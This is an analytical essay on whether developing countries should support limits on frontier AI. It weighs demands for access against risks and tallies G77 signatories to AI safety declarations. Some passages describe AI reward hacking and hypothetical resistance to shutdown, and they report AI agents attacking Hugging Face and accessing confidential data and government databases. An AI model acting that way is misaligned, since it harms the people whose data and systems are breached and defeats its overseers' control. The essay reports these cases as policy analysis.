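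Governments concerned about access to AI have a recent precedent to consider. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that largely exempted 18 allies, none of them in the G77, and set quotas for most other countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply with it. The Biden administration mainly wanted to keep chips from China and protect an American lead, not to slow AI down, but a developer in Bangalore would have had the same trouble buying chips if slowing AI had been the goal.

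The companies' proposals at the Security Council only partly addressed the complaint. Amodei suggested evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua, and Altman wanted common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Pakistan would benefit from learning more about the models under such arrangements, but it would not gain a model or a vote. Bengio came closer to Dar's concern when he named concentration of power as one of three major threats from frontier AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

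### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

Indian officials made a very similar argument about nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested one in 1964. India first tested a device in 1974 and never signed the treaty.

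India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh objected that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the division between the five recognized nuclear powers and everyone else permanent by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The five had no timetable for disarming, and they relied on nuclear weapons for their own security while telling other countries that such weapons would make the world less safe. Singh thought India could accept global disarmament or an equal right to security for all, but not a privilege that depended on when a country had first tested.

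A capability limit on AI could create the same kind of privilege for countries that had advanced models before the agreement, as the nuclear treaty did for those that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. Under Singh's principle, the leaders would then have to put their existing models under the same restrictions as everyone's future ones. The inequality might also do more harm than it did in the nuclear case, because a country could still develop economically without a bomb but may fall behind in medicine, software and science all at once without capable AI. The five nuclear powers named in the treaty are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. "The authority to speak for humanity carries an obligation to represent it," Shettima said of the council, where Nigeria is demanding permanent African seats.

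Most developing countries nevertheless rejected Singh's conclusion. All but a few joined the treaty and stayed in it. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs and had just emerged from apartheid, helped to broker the treaty's extension in 1995. These countries seem to have judged that an unequal treaty was better than a world with many more nuclear powers, especially among their neighbours. Even if Singh's charge is accurate, whether a country should sign also depends on how dangerous the technology is and what the treaty offers the excluded countries in return.

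### China's claim to speak for developing countries

China, one of the treaty's five privileged states, now presents itself as an opponent of technological privilege. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for equal weight on development and security. In their account, he neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected one, saying that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, a position close to India's.

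Equal weight is convenient for China because it lets China side with governments that put access first without ruling out a later agreement with the United States about risk. Chinese regulators take some of the risks seriously, and on 14 September they released a third version of their AI safety framework. Zhang (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the companies' invitation as evidence of China's commitment to openness and "win-win cooperation". Yet 尚 and 谭 list four invited speakers at the meeting, none from a Chinese company.

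China has also begun to build an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was a founding member and called the initiative a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all". Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, so its membership is weak evidence of how other developing countries see the project. Better evidence is that more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024.

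China's interests in access overlap considerably with those of poorer countries. American chip controls hold back Chinese developers, so a general principle against gatekeeping helps China argue against the controls. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models. A Kenyan or Indonesian company that builds on one gets a capable system cheaply, and China gains a user that might otherwise have depended on an American supplier.

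China's interests diverge from those of developing countries over who decides the limits on AI. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling near the current frontier, China would be among the countries allowed to keep the most advanced systems, just as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized it as a nuclear power. A country that spoke for developing countries would offer them some say over its own laboratories, for example a vote on what Chinese companies may train or release. Fu made no such offer in Xinhua's account. India is competing for the same role. Jaishankar chaired a meeting of "like-minded" Global South countries on the sidelines of the Assembly and warned there against new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

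### Whether governments speak for their citizens

A government that asks for access may want it for its ministries and the companies close to them. Milei's promise of limited liability is a clear example. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, a cap on what the company owes leaves the customer with the rest of the loss. National models could bring contracts to a few large Indian companies long before they help farmers in Bihar.

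Some of these governments also limit their own citizens' access to technology. The digital rights group Access Now counted 84 internet shutdowns in India and 21 in Pakistan in 2024. Pakistani authorities suspended mobile services nationwide on election day that February. When such governments demand a right to shape their own AI ecosystems, the right belongs to the state, and officials can use it against the people it is supposed to benefit.

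These doubts don't invalidate the demand for access. Milei won a free election in 2023 on a promise to shrink the state, so he may represent his voters quite well on regulation. Opinion surveys are a better guide to what citizens want than either ministers or their critics. The Southern civil society coalitions behind the July joint statement, which are critical of both ministries and technology companies, want much the same access. They disagree with the governments about surveillance, because they want a moratorium that would cover spyware and remote identification, and states are the main customers for both.

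## The case that developing countries should back limits themselves

A ban on spyware would not protect developing countries from whatever the frontier laboratories build next. Some researchers, many of them African, therefore think these countries should try to restrain frontier AI for their own sake. They accept most of the complaints about access but expect the failures of advanced AI to hurt poorer countries at least as badly as rich ones. Some political leaders agree. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", and that failing to take up the regulation of AI and big technology companies would be unforgivable, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

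### Six reasons to worry

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made the argument at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Three of the five authors had worked at the ILINA Program, the African training scheme. The paper uses "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024 its authors expected such systems within five to ten years.

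Their first reason is economic. Poorer countries have usually grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If software and robots do the same work for less, companies in rich countries can bring that work home, and the exporters lose their main advantage. Access to AI would not solve this, because a German retailer that buys shirts from Bangladesh would have the same AI. This loss of work is still a forecast, though, and Philippine outsourcing was adding jobs as recently as 2024.

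Abungu and colleagues also expect more destructive wars. An army that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so its leaders risk less politically by attacking, and swarms of drones would let small groups do what once took an army. Some scholars doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that outside powers have reportedly armed the factions fighting in Sudan, and that smuggling and falling prices would spread AI weapons further.

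AI could make dictatorships harder to remove. A dictator needs informers, censors and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order or join a coup. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock and would be less likely to disobey or rebel. Courts and civil society groups in many developing countries are too weak to prevent this. This complicates the plan to press these countries' governments for limits, since some of them might use AI against their citizens.

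The fourth reason is the risk that AI will manipulate people. People in several large developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and in 2020 only 66 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read, against a world average of 89 per cent. The inference that these populations would be easier to manipulate is based partly on research about who believes false scientific claims, not who can resist a persuasive machine.

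They also worry about culture. Models learn mostly from Western text, and developers then adjust them using human ratings or written principles that carry their own cultural assumptions. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, probably because of human ratings. This concern is a better reason to help countries build their own models than to slow frontier development, since a weaker model would be just as Western.

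Finally, highly capable AI could kill many people without anyone intending it. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, and the system may learn to collect the reward without doing what they wanted. A capable system might then acquire resources or resist being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. At worst, the paper says, this could end in human extinction, which would also kill people who had neither built the technology nor gained much from it. Its example, in 2024, was an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so events have strengthened this reason more than any of the others.

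Abungu and colleagues want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They do not ask for a ban or a pause. Many of their fears about surveillance and war would call for rules on how AI is used. Only the danger from uncontrolled systems, and perhaps the economic danger, clearly supports a limit on how powerful AI becomes.

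### Why the same shock does more damage

All six dangers threaten rich countries too, but poorer ones have less protection against them. Writers often call this "exposure", but in Singh and Vale's terms it is mostly "vulnerability".

In 2022, for example, criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost at about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP. The same share of US GDP would be some $600 billion. The criminals did not need AI, but AI makes such attacks cheaper to repeat.

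Poor countries also have weaker health care and social insurance. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, they would probably wait longest for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans had received a full course of Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about seven in ten people in high-income countries. If AI destroyed jobs, most workers in poor countries would have no benefits to fall back on. The International Labour Organization estimates that social protection of any kind reaches about 10 per cent of people in low-income countries and 86 per cent in high-income ones.

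This argument has two limits. First, a village without electricity has little for hackers to attack, so the countries in most danger from cyberattacks are probably those that have put their banking and public services online faster than they have learned to defend them. That group is growing, since about 45 African governments now run digital services. Second, weak protection would make no difference in a catastrophe that killed everyone. The argument works best for shocks between these extremes, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a payment system.

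### Incidents so far

Developing countries are already among the victims of AI-assisted attacks. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) summarises cases that Anthropic found while investigating misuse of its model, Claude. In the most serious case, attackers used Claude to help break into a North African government's technology authority, exposing more than 300,000 national identity records and data from over 500,000 companies. In Mali, someone used Claude to profile opposition figures. In Kenya, where elections are due in 2027, it produced batches of 50 tweets made to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

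These cases resemble the repression and manipulation that Abungu and colleagues predicted, but they show only that people tried. Anthropic says it disrupted most of the influence campaigns, and nobody knows how many Kenyans the tweets persuaded. A technology executive quoted by the institute said that humans still take some part in most intrusions. Interpol found that 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa is AI-enabled, but that figure does not measure how much of the crime would have happened without AI.

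Whitehead (2026), in *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, reported in October that agents from several providers had accessed personal and confidential data at Indian organisations during research and testing. This is closer to the danger of uncontrolled AI than a crime is, and it affected a country where no leading laboratory is based. A month later, India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

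In early December, *AI-powered hacks cripple government services* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that governments around the world were disabling services because of AI-driven attacks. Ghana had also lowered its transaction limits after cyberattacks on banks, though AI's role in those attacks is unclear.

These incidents make it much harder for a minister in a poorer country to dismiss frontier AI as a problem only for California. They don't prove that poorer countries suffer more. The Center on International Cooperation noted that an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government database of health statistics, and nobody seems to have compared the losses.

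### What countries without frontier laboratories can do

Even if the danger is real, a developing country may have no control over it. In 2023, most work on governing catastrophic AI risk focused on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan thought this focus was a mistake, and in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) they made four claims about how countries such as India and Singapore could make a difference.

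The first was about computing power. Developers train frontier models in large data centres, and a host government could inspect these and require reports of large training runs. It could also insist on a pause on its own supercomputers when a model looked both capable and misaligned. The 2023 paper used a minimum size of about 10 megawatts and cited India's AIRAWAT, then the world's 75th fastest supercomputer. The largest training sites now draw hundreds of megawatts, so many of the facilities it considered are far too small for frontier training.

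Bigger data centers are planned, however. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and Google announced a $15 billion project in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam that October. The claim is therefore stronger now for India and the United Arab Emirates and weaker for almost every other country. Even these two countries need American chips, and the paper's assumption that India would have little trouble buying them looked doubtful when the Biden administration announced its quotas.

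The second claim is weaker now than when it was made. Developers relied heavily on people to compare a model's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many of these workers were in countries such as Kenya and India. The authors proposed higher minimum wages and taxes for this work, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. But developers now do much of their training on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its R1 model, released in January 2025. The authors had conceded that other methods might displace human raters and that rich companies might pay the higher costs.

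The proposal was also flawed from the start because human feedback was the main way to make models refuse harmful requests, and a tax on it might have led to less careful training rather than fewer powerful models. Higher wages would still have helped the workers.

Later events support the third claim, about open-weight models, though not quite in the way expected. The fear was that skilled developers in India or Singapore would train a powerful open model further into a dangerous one. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, November 2026) describes hackers who ran an open-source agent mainly on DeepSeek's models. They had set it up to act as an expert in attacking networks, and it helped them collect data and erase their tracks. If attackers can do this with ready-made models, then rules for the people who deploy AI matter in many more countries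 than the two with the most skilled developers.

The fourth claim was that developing countries can shape international rules when they act together. The examples were nuclear weapons, climate change and medicines. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. In 2001, with AIDS devastating southern Africa, African governments and allies such as Brazil and India asked for a special discussion of access to medicines. That November, World Trade Organization members confirmed that a government could license companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import the copies.

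This was a real victory, but those governments wanted permission to do something themselves. A coalition on AI would have the harder task of restraining companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou. The United States and China have meanwhile made their own narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

The paper also warned that if developing countries came to believe highly capable AI was crucial to their development, they might support weaker international rules and use lax laws at home to attract AI laboratories. Milei's promises to AI companies fit that prediction closely.

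### Leverage and scarce officials

Most countries have no gigawatt data centre and only one vote at the UN. In their CIGI paper, Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that such a government can do little alone. Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and the computers that run the model may be abroad. These governments are also short of expertise and money, and Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society.

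A large developing country can sometimes restrict an AI company on its own. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and let it resume only after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to object. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, and Meta would lose little by ignoring a smaller market such as Malawi.

Smaller countries would therefore have to work together. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, suggest that regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientists and speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks. This would save officials' time, and a bloc is harder to ignore than one ministry. Abungu and colleagues suggested in the 2023 paper that aid and loan conditions could persuade reluctant governments to tax data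 labelling. That idea is less attractive, and many governments would call it gatekeeping.

### Whether safety spending pays for itself

Even a government with capable officials may prefer to spend its money on clinics and power lines rather than on AI safety. Wiaterek and colleagues answer that lasting innovation requires safety, so governments don't have to choose between the two. They published this on the day the Red Lines campaign began, and Perlo worked for the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the campaign.

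Part of their case is about avoided losses. Besides the attack on Costa Rica, they cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10 per cent of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. These two figures are inconsistent, and a finance minister who checked them might reasonably doubt the rest of the case. Africa's GDP was roughly $2.7 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion was about 0.15 per cent of it.

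They also draw on the history of other technologies. The Philippines spent over $2 billion on a nuclear plant at Bataan that never produced power. They blame this failure on neglect of local risks, and contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach, which builds safety standards into its help for countries adopting nuclear technology. Kenyans adopted M-PESA, a mobile money-transfer service, because strong institutions and good security made them trust it. India promoted digital public infrastructure with safeguards from the outset, and gained influence over international rules in the process.

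The paper's examples give its argument mixed support. The Philippine government abandoned the finished Bataan nuclear plant in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, so a sceptic could say that safety fears stopped an innovation. M-PESA's operator had to keep customers' money in trust at commercial banks, which supports the argument, but Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, years before the country had a law on such payments. A few well-chosen safeguards may work better than a full set of rules.

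All of these examples concern whether a product works reliably where people use it, and none involves a system that escapes its developers' control. Wiaterek and Perlo advise researchers in these countries to work on locally relevant problems, such as the safety of models in local languages and AI's effects on informal work, rather than repeat what others already do. This advice is sensible, but it leaves catastrophic risk mainly to the regional bodies.

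Safety spending of this kind can reduce the damage from frontier AI, because a bank with good defences is safer from any attacker, but it does almost nothing to reduce the chance that a laboratory elsewhere loses control of a model. A government could accept the whole argument, spend generously on safety and still vote against every limit on frontier AI.

The case for limits has to rest on the simpler argument that countries that cannot control a danger at its source have a reason to support rules for those who can. Voting for such rules also costs far less than running a regulator. Abungu and colleagues claim only that catastrophic AI is one of several important problems, not that it is the most important. But countries that vote for a limit would lose something if it also delayed cheap models.

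### How campaigners answered the demands for access

Campaigners responded quickly to the speeches of September 2026. Dunya News reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had called for "responsible pacing", said developing nations should have an equal voice on AI. This met Mottley's demand for a say, at least in principle, but did not address Dar's concern about access.

The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, replied on 24 September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and capacity-building but wanted every country to act immediately in four ways:

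- License AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it.
- Make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives when the harm is significant.
- Halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.
- Exclude companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

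Some limits could suit a country that imports its AI. Pakistan could make OpenAI liable for harm to Pakistanis without anyone's permission. A threat by India to ban ChatGPT would be serious because India is one of its largest markets. If Barbados alone banned ChatGPT, it would mostly deprive its own citizens, some of whom would get around the ban.

Requiring a license before development could become the kind of gate Dar feared. No company can yet guarantee control of a highly capable system, so a strict regulator would have to refuse everyone, which would preserve the leaders' advantage.

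Aguirre said that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and help people, but he did not address the requests for technology transfer, affordable access or local models. President Emmanuel Macron of France came closer to addressing them when he told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to check the systems it uses, according to Xinhua. He also said that France would take part in the race to build frontier models, a race Aguirre wants governments to stop.

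## Who has signed, by country, and how they were recruited

In November 2026 Macron's government published the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, a Gulf kingdom of about 1.6 million people, was the only G77 member among them.

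Developing countries are under-represented in these campaigns, as critics often point out by citing lists like this one. But the shortfall is much larger in some campaigns than in others, and two early declarations had substantial support from developing countries.

### How to count

Individuals are often harder to assign to a country than governments are. Maria Ressa, who signed the Red Lines call, co-founded the news site Rappler in Manila and also teaches at Columbia University in New York. Counting by affiliation is better than counting by origin, because signatories publish their affiliations, while anyone counting by origin has to guess from surnames. A generous version of this method accepts any listed affiliation in a G77 country, so Ressa counts as a Philippine signatory. Even this version probably understates how many signatories grew up in developing countries, because it counts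 migrants by where they work. A Nigerian engineer in Google's London office, for example, counts as British.

Individuals, organisations and governments need separate counts, and China needs its own column.

A raw share means little until it is compared with the size of the group. The representation ratio does this:

representation ratio = group's share of signatories ÷ group's share of the comparison population

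A ratio of 1 means the group signed in proportion to its size, and 0.5 means it supplied half as many signatories as its size would suggest. For governments, a sensible comparison population is the UN's 193 member states. For individuals and organisations, it is the world's people, about 61 per cent of whom live in G77 countries other than China.

### Finland and Norway's call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their call on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council discussed AI. They want companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Under their proposal, UN members would explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification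 and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories. Two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The signatories therefore represent 20 countries, which matches the number in the Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

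The G77's 134 listed members include China and the State of Palestine, which is not a full UN member. Without those two, 132 remain, and the calculation is:

- share of signatories: 5 ÷ 20 = 25 per cent
- share of UN members: 132 ÷ 193 = 68.4 per cent
- representation ratio: 25 ÷ 68.4 = 0.37

Leaving China and Palestine in the comparison gives 0.36, so excluding them makes little difference here. One in four countries outside the G77 signed at launch, compared with only one in 26 inside it.

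Even 0.37 overstates how well the list represents the Global South. Bahrain, Singapore and the UAE are rich countries, and the UAE is a major investor in AI. Most people would call only two of the five, Kenya and South Africa, developing countries. The five together have about 140 million people, less than 3 per cent of the G77's population outside China. No signatory represents Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands, and none leads a country that the World Bank classes as low-income.

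The ratio depends partly on using G77 membership to define the Global South. Türkiye and Kazakhstan also signed, and both are middle-income countries outside the G77 and the core of the Western alliance. Counting them as Southern would raise the ratio to about 0.5. Consistency would then require adding other middle-income countries outside the G77, such as Mexico, to the comparison population, which would bring the ratio back down slightly.

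The call remains open to other leaders, so these figures describe the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. Either another country had joined or the article counted Finland twice. A 21st country would change the ratio to 0.42 if it belonged to the G77 and 0.35 if it did not.

Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The first two build most frontier models. Nearly all the countries that build none were missing as well. Brazil and Pakistan had not signed either, although Lula and Dar both asked for restraint at the UN that week.

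### Earlier declarations and the Paris Call

Developing countries had a larger share in the first government statements on frontier AI. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments signed a statement warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Computer Weekly lists 28 governments and the European Union as signatories. Eleven of those governments belong to the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE. The ratio is 0.57, not counting China, which also signed.

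A ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was almost as representative. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names 27 governments and the EU. Ten of the governments were G77 members, for a ratio of 0.54. China did not sign this one. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons.

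Governments of developing countries have signed warnings about catastrophic misuse, some of them repeatedly. Kenya, Singapore and the UAE signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and also signed the statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia signed the first two statements but had not signed the third when it was launched.

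There are two plausible reasons for their absence. One is that the later call asks for more. The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little, while mandatory testing and an international institution could limit what a government does with its own AI industry. That would fit India's insistence on national control and Nigeria's impatience with "paranoia". The other is that they weren't asked, or were asked too late to get approval at home. Brazil's absence fits this second explanation better, since Lula wanted more regulation. The lists alone don't show which reason applied, and both probably played a part.

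In February 2025, governments at the Paris AI summit signed a much broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 signatory countries. Sixteen are G77 members, excluding China, and they include Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal. More Southern governments signed than at Bletchley, but the ratio fell to 0.40 because almost every European Union country signed too.

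The ratio can therefore mislead on its own, because a group's share of the signatories shrinks when others join. The share of G77 countries that signed, by contrast, rose from 8 per cent at Bletchley to 12 per cent in Paris. Finland and Norway's call scored lower than Bletchley and Paris on both measures, with under 4 per cent of G77 countries signing.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 did even worse. Only one of the six governments that signed belongs to the G77, which gives a ratio of 0.24, though one more G77 government would raise it to 0.42. Ten companies also signed, none of them with headquarters in a G77 country. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Japan's Sakana AI. The four civil society signatories are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Yoshua Bengio, Henry Papadatos and Nicolas Miailhe, who signed for the first three,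 had also signed the Red Lines call.

The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared public repository. This could help a health ministry in Nairobi that cannot test models itself. They also want an existing network of evaluators to make its results more accessible to countries in different regions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where the participants agreed that immediate results are needed, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference could matter to governments without their own evaluators, which have no other way of knowing whether a company keeps its promises.

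### The Red Lines call

The Red Lines campaign began with more than 200 individuals, 70 organisations and 20 partner organisations, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). It now advertises more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations.

The campaign's home page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, shows portraits of 65 people. Four work in China, and seven (11 per cent, a ratio of 0.18) have an affiliation in a G77 country. The seven are Ressa, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, the former Peruvian president Francisco Sagasti, the former Argentine minister Gustavo Béliz, Gbenga Sesan and Adetola Salau of Nigeria, and Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa.

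The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists a further 227 initial signatories. Fourteen have an affiliation in a G77 country and five work in China. The fourteen include a judge on Senegal's supreme court, the founder of the Kenyan legal technology group Lawyers Hub and a science director in the Lagos state education ministry. The ratio for this longer list is only 0.10.

Together the two lists contain 292 people, 21 of them (7 per cent) from the G77 and nine from China. Four of the 21 are from Nigeria, and two each are from Brazil, India and the Philippines. None are from Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Egypt or the Democratic Republic of Congo, which together have nearly 800 million people.

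The same page has an open list of several hundred later signatories. It includes a Brazilian technology ambassador and the head of Media Rights Agenda, the Nigerian group that later joined the call for a moratorium, but also students, schoolteachers and at least two Catholic priests. Some people appear twice, and many give too little information to assign them to a country, so the open list can't support a precise ratio.

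Organisations do better than individuals. After removing a duplicate, there are about 100, of which at least 15 are from G77 countries and four from China. The ratio is about 0.25. The 15 are:

- from Africa, Paradigm Initiative, the Centre for Information Technology and Development, Tech Hive Advisory and the Africa Tech for Development Initiative, all Nigerian, and Gambia Participates
- from South Asia, Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law in India, ChildSafeNet and the Center for Media Research in Nepal, and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication
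- from Southeast Asia, the Manushya Foundation and AI Safety Vietnam
- from Latin America, Colombia's Gabo Foundation and Brazil's Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet

Most of these groups work on digital rights, the media or child protection, and only AI Safety Vietnam has AI safety in its name. The Red Lines campaign has therefore attracted groups concerned with present harms, as did the later call for a moratorium. But signing takes little effort, and 15 groups are a small fraction of the thousands that do such work.

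### The counts side by side

The ratio can't be calculated for the Statement on Superintelligence because the published total of more than 71,000 signatures doesn't show where the signatories live, and the celebrities and scientists named in newspapers are not a fair sample of the rest. A ratio of 1 would require about 43,000 signatures from G77 countries other than China. An English-language petition from an American nonprofit has probably not come close, but this is a guess.

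| Text | Signatories counted | G77 without China | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 governments | 11 (39%) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 governments | 10 (37%) | 0 | 0.54 |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | 58 governments | 16 (28%) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Red Lines call, people on the home page | 65 individuals | 7 (11%) | 4 | 0.18 |
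| Red Lines call, other initial signatories | 227 individuals | 14 (6%) | 5 | 0.10 |
| Red Lines call, organisations | about 100 | at least 15 (15%) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | more than 71,000 individuals | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Finland and Norway's call, September 2026 | 20 governments | 5 (25%) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments | 1 (17%) | 0 | 0.24 |

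The ratios for governments are based on UN membership and the others on world population, so 0.37 and 0.18 do not mean that Finland and Norway were twice as inclusive as the Red Lines organisers.

Classification errors would change these results little. Some signatories are hard to classify, such as the two Red Lines signatories who work for AI Safety Asia, which has no obvious single country. Counting every doubtful person as Southern, and Mexicans as well, would raise the G77's share of the 292 from 7 to about 9 per cent. Assigning Ressa to Columbia University would lower the share by a third of a percentage point. No reasonable set of choices would bring the individual ratio close to 1.

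The choice of comparison population matters far more. Eight of the 292 Red Lines signatories, or 2.7 per cent, have affiliations in Africa. Africa has about 19 per cent of the world's people, so the call under-represents it by a factor of seven relative to population. An organiser could object that the call is an appeal by experts, whom nobody expects to be spread evenly over the world's population. Okolo put Africa's share of publications at AI conferences at under 0.05 per cent, and relative to that share the call over-represents Africa more than fiftyfold.

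Both calculations are correct, but each is relevant to a different complaint. The comparison with researchers is fair if the organisers only want to show that informed people are worried. But they ask governments to prohibit things on behalf of humanity, and they invited novelists, actors and former presidents to sign, so the comparison with population is better.

### How many countries any AI initiative reaches

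The range of countries represented in the campaigns is not unusually narrow by the standards of AI diplomacy. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, looked at seven major international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

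These 118 countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's members. Finland and Norway's call drew in few of them. Of its five G77 signatories, only Bahrain seems to have been among the 118. Of the other four, Kenya, Singapore and the UAE had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, and South Africa had endorsed the G20's AI principles.

In July 2026, when the UN opened its Global Dialogue in Geneva to every member state, it counted 111 countries as first-time participants. The two figures measure different things, so the difference of seven is not the number of countries still outside. The advisory body counted countries that had joined an agreement or helped to draft one, while a country could become a participant in Geneva by sending a diplomat. But many developing countries came when they were invited, which makes it harder to believe that they stay off these lists because they have no interest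 in the subject.

### How organisers found their signatories

Støre recruited Canada by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) write in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report, that Prime Minister Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Zeff and colleagues describe the group as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers who are reacting to what they see as American reluctance to address the risks.

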